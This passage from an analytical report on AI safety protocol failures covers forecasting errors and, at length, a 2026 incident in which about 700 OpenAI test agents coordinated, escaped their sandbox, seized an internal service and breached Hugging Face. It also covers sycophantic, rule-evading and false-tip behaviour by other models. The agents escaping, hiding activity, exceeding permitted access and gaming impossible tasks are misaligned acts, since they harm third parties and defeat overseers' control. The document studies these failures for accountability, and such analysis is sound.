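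The Carnegie Endowment is more cautious about whether TEPCO could have predicted the wave, which it calls "conceivable". Even the wave heights in the studies that TEPCO showed the regulator were well below 14 metres, so a wall built to those heights would not have kept the water out. Backup power on higher ground might have helped even without an exact forecast.

### Forecasts of AI progress

There are few AI disasters to compare with predictions, but forecasters have made many predictions about how much models would improve by a given date. If they underestimate the pace, a company may have a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready.

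Todd (2026) scored a range of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Many came from LEAP, a forecasting panel whose members include AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good records of predicting world events).

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
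| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd in 2025: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd in 2025: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
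| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd finds that what they expected within six months generally took six to 18. Prominent predictions did worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026, four of the five predictions the site had settled were wrong, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

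The misses in the table may all have occurred because progress sped up in 2024 and, as Todd explains, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. If it had not, many of the same forecasts might have been too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on GDP or employment.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, at first overestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75 per cent, a pace at which a development that the scenario places 12 months ahead takes 16 months. By November 2026, however, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The AI Futures Project's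 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario and called it "very unexpected". The group now expects AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

METR also measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled roughly every seven months. A company that relied on this older trend would have expected a tenfold increase to take about 23 months, but at the newer rate it takes about 12.

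METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If this also applies to the newest estimate, 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

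A model with a long time horizon on some tasks can be worse at other work. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In its latest tests, METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Todd and Naam can both be right, because forecasters can underestimate test scores and still overestimate what those scores imply for everyday work.

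### One forecaster's record

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, publishes her forecasts and later reviews her errors. In December 2024, she somewhat overestimated most benchmark scores for 2025. She also expected leading AI companies to reach $17 billion in annualised revenue, but they reached about $30 billion.

In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After a model reached about 12 hours the next month, she called that forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, so her original forecast looks better than the revised one, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. Her forecast for mathematics was worse. She was about 80 per cent confident that at the end of 2026 AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good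 enough for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

Cotra was most surprised when she helped METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face incident. She had assumed that a few agents had got out separately, but found that more than a thousand had communicated and worked together. She had also been wrong about what the agents were trying to achieve, how far they would give up their own tasks to help the group, and whether they would try to falsify records of their actions.

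Cotra had a trend line that gave her a reasonable estimate of the time horizon, but she had no trend line for how agents would behave together. She was also wrong about an event that had already happened. OpenAI held the records, and she had started from what the company had made public. This is Turner's problem of scattered information, here split between people inside the company who held it and people outside who could interpret it.

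In August 2026, Cotra predicted that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company. Nobody can score this prediction until the end of February 2027.

### Thresholds for abilities nobody has seen

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. When few people owned cars, for example, a city could easily have kept its centre free of them, but hardly anyone knew how traffic would affect the city.

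Frontier safety policies try to avoid the dilemma by setting thresholds in advance, but it is hard to write thresholds for abilities nobody has seen. A threshold set as a score on a named test is precise but covers only the dangers its writers imagined. A phrase such as "could cause severe harm" covers more, but people can dispute whether a model meets it when a launch is waiting.

A precise threshold can also become outdated quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of it and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November, the foundation verified the first score of 100 per cent, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. If a rule had required new safeguards at 90 per cent, that score would have seemed remote in March. By November, the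 model would have triggered the rule on the adapted setup but not on the standard one.

A company can allow for some of this by acting early. Suppose it believes that an agent becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours, and it tests its models every three months. At METR's rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 between tests. If the measured horizon could also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the company should act when a test shows

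100 / (1.8 × 2.3) ≈ 24 hours.

This margin protects against a known ability growing at a known rate, but not against kinds of behaviour that the tests don't look for.

### Warnings that somebody gave

Some failures happened even though people had already identified the risk. Engineers at NASA gave a realistic estimate of the shuttle's risk, TEPCO had studies of larger waves, and Union Carbide's own team warned about Bhopal two years before the gas escaped. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) attributes such disasters to blind spots, denial of risk, and structures that obstruct information. Better forecasting might remove a blind spot, but it does little when managers deny a risk their staff have already described.

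Hindsight also makes the warning that came true stand out, as it did at Texas City. Beforehand, a manager may have many warnings and no obvious way to tell which will come true.

But a manager doesn't have to believe a warning to act on it. Suppose a plant's backup power would cost $50 million to move to higher ground. A warning implies a 4 per cent chance of a flood over the plant's life, which would do $100 billion of damage, and the manager thinks there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the warning is right. If moving the backup power would prevent the damage, it saves an expected

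0.05 × 0.04 × $100 billion = $200 million,

or four times its cost. If the move cost $500 million, the same calculation would tell the manager not to make it. So the fact that somebody gave a warning isn't enough to show that ignoring it was unreasonable. It also matters how credible the warning was and how much it would have cost to act.

### Protocols that assume surprise

Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. An AI company could follow this advice by releasing a model to a few users first, making every approval expire when the model changes, and giving agents only the access a task needs. These measures don't require anyone to predict exactly what will go wrong, just as backup power on higher ground protects a plant from a burst pipe as well as a tsunami. A sandbox depends more on foresight because its designers have to make assumptions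 about what a model under test might attempt, as OpenAI did.

General precautions have limits too. A company can reverse a release only if it notices the problem in time, and it can't take back a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) it has published. It also can't work out from "expect surprises" how much protection is enough, and taken literally, the advice could justify never releasing anything. The company still needs forecasts to decide how soon to build particular safeguards and how much to spend on them. General precautions also cost money every day, whether or not a surprise comes, so managers may be tempted to cut them to save money, as managers at Bhopal did when they shut down the refrigeration.

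## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. OpenAI later published much of what its staff saw and decided each time, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most failures of an AI safety protocol.

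The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attacking agents copied four private code repositories and some other internal data. About 95 per cent of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a commercial product.

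### What staff saw and what they did

The dates in this table come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices an agent exchanging unauthorised messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the later July response remain unaware of the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
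| 4 and 5 July | An internal service fails, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | They take the service offline, withdraw the agents' credentials and begin repairs |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service is running | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
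| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They tell Hugging Face and block the evaluation entirely |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI let an evaluation run after the sighting in late May. According to OpenAI's own account, however, the May events happened during training runs, and the first recorded decision to let an evaluation continue came on 27 June.

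Agents had gained administrator-level control of the internal service the day before that decision. The responders do not seem to have noticed this on 27 June, although they found that agents were passing messages and reaching into other parts of the network. OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons for letting the run continue. The agents kept control for another week, until their heavy use of the service made it fail late on 4 July.

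The repairs worked only briefly. The earliest run in the records that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI's log shows agents on the public internet again about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July. The agents first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July.

OpenAI took nine more days to connect the attack to its own agents. The alert on 19 July concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's systems, and the company had no alarm that detected the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably have found out soon anyway, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records.

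According to the dates in the report, all three alerts (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) came on weekends, and the second was the day after the Fourth of July. OpenAI does not mention how many people were working at those times, which an accident investigator would ask.

### Why the July response went ahead without the earlier warning

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, explains that one team had seen the messages and the internet access in late May. But the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that agents had set up a way to communicate, or understand why it mattered.

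The responders who handled the alert on 27 June had also found the messages, eight days before the investigation of the outage. At least two groups therefore had the information, and the July leaders apparently didn't get it from either, so the problem can't have been only a gap between researchers and security staff.

The way people classified the problem may have contributed. A security team that finds an intruder in a server asks how the intruder got in, closes that route and restores the service. OpenAI's responders did this within two days, removing exposed credentials, blocking the weakness they had found and reporting it to the software's maker. But these intruders were OpenAI's own agents, so the company could also have asked why they were attacking the server and whether the next batch would do the same. The experimental model had been in training while agents had unauthorised access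 to messages and the internet. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour, and closing one route did not change that.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that even after the attack on Hugging Face, the company at first saw it "primarily as a security issue". The company later understood that the models had resorted to forbidden methods because their tasks were hard.

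Turner's account of scattered information fits these events well, but someone must first recognise that an observation is worth reporting. A researcher who sees an agent reach the internet during an experiment may assume it is a fault in the experiment and move on. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take expertise from several teams.

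Some of this is inference. When OpenAI published its report, it was still reviewing the working practices that had shaped its staff's decisions.

### Safeguards that were off

OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. If classifiers block a hacking task, even a capable model will score badly, and the company may then release it with weaker protection.

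After the incident, OpenAI measured how much its usual safeguards would have helped. The instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The automatic reviewer that OpenAI recommends to users of its coding agent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tried it on. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but they suggest that the exception for testing removed a great deal of protection.

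The need to measure a model's full ability doesn't justify removing every safeguard. Blocking a request lowers the model's score, but a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning and alerts a person if something looks wrong doesn't affect the score unless somebody stops the run. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations, where it had also removed other protections.

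According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents had begun exchanging messages about two and a half days before the breach. But OpenAI's engineers had used their knowledge of the incident to make the system better at recognising this behaviour, so an incident they had not seen would be a fairer test.

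Paging the team would also have prevented the breach only if the team had then stopped the run. An older security tool had already alerted staff on 27 June, and they had let the run continue. The monitor might have given them clearer evidence, since it examines an agent's reasoning as well as its network activity. Even so, OpenAI emphasises better detection and gives little attention to the earlier alert.

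### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

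Some of these tasks may have no legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked, and it had given some of them far more computing effort than its customers can buy.

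The agent's situation resembles that of British Rail's shunters, who could not finish the job within the rules. OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks, but it had its models' past results, which could have shown it where to look for such tasks.

The evaluators could have had someone check the 198 unsolved tasks, removed those that were clearly broken, and watched the remaining runs more closely. Removing all 198 would have been a poor solution, because a task that no earlier model solved can show whether a more capable one can solve it. Limiting the models' effort could also have hidden an ability that appears only after long work. OpenAI now also trains its models to report a broken task and stop.

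### Warnings from employees

The evidence that production pressure played a part comes mainly from journalists. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report from September, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the incident. The employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safety measures in response.

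凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said OpenAI takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He accepted that the company needed to improve its practices faster and said it had slowed some development to strengthen security. He does not dispute the emails in this account.

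Emails are good evidence because people wrote them before anyone knew the outcome. They are closer to the internal records that Barkett and colleagues lacked. But the public has not seen the messages that the newspaper's reporters saw, and the employees spoke anonymously. It is also unclear whether the two employees had ExploitGym in mind, or how many other warnings the same executives received that year.

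The release schedule also explains the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol better than that of the experimental model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI was preparing Sol for customers, so a delay to its tests could have delayed a product. It did not plan to release the experimental model. Pressure to release products could still have affected that model's tests, for example by leaving the security team understaffed, but nobody has published evidence of this.

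Outsiders also had trouble getting attention, as in the disasters Turner studied. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, first disparaged how far they had gone, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500.

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board for years, in some cases before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. In August, an executive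 reportedly moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

These complaints were mostly about outsiders stealing the company's secrets, so they were not warnings that its own agents would break out. But they suggest that leaders were used to hearing about weak security and carrying on anyway.

### Judging the decisions without hindsight

The alert that on-call staff saw on 27 June stands out in hindsight, but it reported hacking during a hacking test. Staff may have seen many similar alerts that did not indicate a real problem, though OpenAI has not said how many.

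But the staff didn't need to think a breach was likely to justify stopping the run. If a breach would do 100 times as much harm as a pause, for example, a pause would be justified if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing a breach.

The responders had also found agents communicating when they should have been isolated and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. Even without knowing anything about Hugging Face, they could see that this went beyond the assigned task.

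Stopping that run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of new runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July. A halt would have helped mainly if it had led to a proper review before the next launch. The decision to resume on 7 July therefore deserves more attention than it has had. OpenAI restarted the same evaluation two days after discovering that agents under test had taken control of one of its own systems.

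The outage had shown that the designers' assumptions about the agents were wrong, which was a reason to doubt the sandbox as a whole before restarting. A reasonable person could still have thought the new arrangement safer than the old, because the responders had fixed every weakness they knew about. The agents went on to exploit one that nobody had known about. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or what evidence that person saw.

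OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it writes that they "should have" done so.

The published record covers too few decisions to show normalization of deviance, in which standards loosen gradually. On 27 June, staff investigated a signal of danger, accepted the risk and carried on, much as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings. But OpenAI responded more strictly on 5 July, when staff took the service offline and paused a number of evaluations. Records of how OpenAI handled similar alerts over the previous year would be much better evidence.

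### Who controlled the evidence

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, whose protocol failed. Three days after OpenAI admitted its involvement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported calls for a fuller explanation. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it about a month later. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings. It was one of the experts OpenAI hired to assist its lawyers, who may have had their own reasons to be careful about what the company published.

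OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues are frank about the limits of their investigation:

- They had six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. The original plan was for two days.
- OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the sightings in May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems.
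- The effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies were all out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators could describe the general terms of their access and state whether, in their view, it had removed anything important without an agreed description.
- They had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

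The outside investigators were restricted to studying what the agents did and why. They did not assess the decision of 27 June or the restart on 7 July, so nobody independent has examined the human decisions in the incident.

The investigators' conclusions also changed as they gained access to more records. OpenAI first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a broader search. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during that visit. If the investigation had ended after four days, the investigators would have published a less accurate account and might not have known it.

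Wijk and colleagues disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their choices during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing, and they praise OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming.

Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI, which had a great deal at stake, decided who would investigate and what they would see. The objection is fair, although OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts about its staff's decisions, including that they saw unauthorised internet access in May. This suggests the company was not intent on hiding its mistakes, but readers still can't tell what it might have left out.

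Hugging Face's separate account provides a partial check on OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face's account includes code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's is almost all text and omits the instructions that researchers gave the agents. But Hugging Face could observe only what happened on its own servers. Outsiders still depend largely on what OpenAI discloses voluntarily, and Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover the experimental model.

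*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents. Investigators could use a subpoena to examine OpenAI's decisions in June and July, much as the Challenger commission used its powers to examine NASA's.

### Which parts of the protocol failed

The incident includes all four ways in which a protocol can fail.

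| Way of failing | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rules do not cover the situation | Staff had no clear triggers for escalating unauthorised contact between agents | Indirect: OpenAI is now writing such triggers |
| A safeguard exists but is not running | OpenAI used reasoning monitors elsewhere but not on these evaluations | OpenAI's direct statement |
| Someone sees a warning and does not act on it | On-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, and executives answered a warning with the schedule | OpenAI's report for the first, emails seen by journalists for the second |
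| Everyone follows the rules and it is still not enough | OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but agents found flaws that nobody knew about | OpenAI's report, and the software maker's help in reproducing the flaws |

The missing monitor could also belong in the first row, and the restart on 7 July is even harder to classify. If OpenAI had no rule about who could approve the restart and on what evidence, the rules were at fault, but if it had one and the approver discounted the outage, the approver ignored a warning.

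OpenAI's report focuses on the unknown flaws, which are the most excusable of these failures. They were also partly a common-cause failure, because the block on internet access and the separation between agents both depended on the same internal service. Agents that misused that service could defeat both safeguards. Later in July, according to Sabin, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool meant to watch for intruders.

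### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The procedure will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and breaking through another company's security. It will also set a response for each level of severity and name the teams that must take part. This should help prevent another failure like the one in May, because a researcher who sees an agent reach the internet won't have to decide alone whether that is important.

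The company also promises to decide who can stop a run, isolate a system, notify anyone affected and approve a restart. Staff who receive a page can now end the experiment themselves. OpenAI is building tools to halt every run of a given evaluation at once, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page. Bainbridge recommended an automatic response for failures that develop too fast for people to handle. The agents at Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to go from a single foothold to administrator-level access in several parts of the system, so a person had time to intervene, but waiting until Monday was too late.

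On 27 June, the run would continue unless someone decided to stop it. Under the 30-minute rule, a run with a severe alert should stop unless staff can show the alert is false. OpenAI separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so about an hour could pass before the run is paused.

The rule applies only to severe alerts, so it would not have stopped the run on 27 June unless someone had rated the alert as severe. The staff would also have had to agree on what counts as a false alert. The alert was accurate, and the responders correctly traced it to a test. But people who expect agents in a hacking test to behave like hackers could still call such an alert a false positive and let the run continue. To prevent this, the written triggers need to state that a real breach of a boundary counts even if it happens during a test.

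OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. To address the common cause, it is also adding a second layer of network isolation that does not depend on the first. Another model reached the internet in September despite these measures, and OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

Technical tests can show whether a monitor raises an alert, but they do not measure human decisions like the one made on 27 June. OpenAI could show whether its new rule has changed such decisions by publishing how many severe alerts its staff have received since August, how many they dismissed within 30 minutes, and how many of those dismissals turned out to be wrong.

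## Incident reports and safety policies across AI companies

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident covers one company over a few weeks. Outsiders who want to know whether its failures are typical have to rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose. Four other cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare the rule, what happened, and how long the problem went unnoticed.

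### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

Before a launch, OpenAI staff ran automated tests, safety tests and a small trial with real users. Experienced employees also talked to the model in what they called a "vibe check". The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company's written guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test before launch measured it.

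Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in the trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI launched it. The company later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared because both the trial and the model's training relied on users' approval. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and the company believes this helped push the model towards agreeing with people. A model that has learned to please users will probably do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased.

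By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The delay was only two or three days, but the update had already reached ChatGPT's users. OpenAI promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. The best evidence that it keeps this promise would be a launch delayed because of testers' concerns.

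### An unauthorised change at xAI

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about other subjects. xAI explained on X the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The changed prompt included an instruction to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI required a review of such changes, but acknowledged that the person had circumvented it.

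Users noticed the change within hours because Grok's replies were public. A change with subtler effects might have lasted much longer. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not name the person who changed the prompt or explain how the review could be skipped.

This was at least the second such case. In February 2025, an employee had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and a senior engineer said the employee had not asked for approval. A review that employees can skip does not reliably prevent unapproved changes. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. xAI attributed this to a code update, so the promises it made in May had evidently left other ways for a bad change to reach the public.

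### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

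In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July, it submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone who matched "the description", though the site had not given one.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. The list covered several obvious dangers, though not a form that looks harmless and leads to a murder investigation. Using randomly chosen live pages also made it hard to foresee where the model would end up.

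The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, and the police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after Claude submitted it, according to the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months, though by Fortune's dates it took nearly three. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

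Another Anthropic incident went unnoticed for even longer, about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 records from cybersecurity evaluations, which found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. In August, while preparing files for METR, staff found records that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. It might have stayed unnoticed if Anthropic had not been preparing to show its records to outsiders. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

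Anthropic at first played down what the incidents implied about Claude. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this position. OpenAI had also first treated the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security issue. Both companies' early explanations pointed to a fault that engineers could fix quickly.

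### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems. But on 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet and sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began looking into it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers.

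Detection had improved a great deal since the summer, when agents controlled an internal service for more than a week before anyone understood what was happening. OpenAI also halted its most valuable work for 11 days, whereas in July it resumed the evaluations after two. This is fairly convincing evidence that the company took the breach seriously, though it was also under much more public scrutiny by then.

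If this alert counted as severe, however, staff took about five times as long to respond as OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows. The alert came at a weekend, like the three in June and July.

### How common such failures are

According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Meta also reported that models had got out of a sandbox during internal testing, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. AISI is a government body with no product to launch, so commercial pressure can't explain every such lapse.

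Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice in such tests. It has since changed that practice.

AISI's count comes to about one run in five. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 records, or one in 47,000. The figures differ so much partly because AISI counted any unsanctioned action with real effects, in runs that all had internet access, while Anthropic looked for break-ins among runs that might have been connected. Neither figure gives the rate of incidents at a typical company.

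Counts of published incidents are also a poor way to compare companies' safety, because companies that look for problems and report them appear worse than companies that stay silent. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents a year. One detects 90 per cent of them and publishes all that it detects, while the other detects 30 per cent and publishes a third of those. The public hears of 18 incidents at the first company and two at the second, so the more careful company appears nine times as dangerous.

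In its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further lapses, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Commenting on an earlier disclosure by Anthropic, O'Reilly praised its openness and supposed that most AI companies would rather have kept quiet. That is a guess, but companies do have an incentive not to disclose their failures. A company missing from this section may have better safeguards than OpenAI or Anthropic, or it may have weaker monitoring and disclose less.

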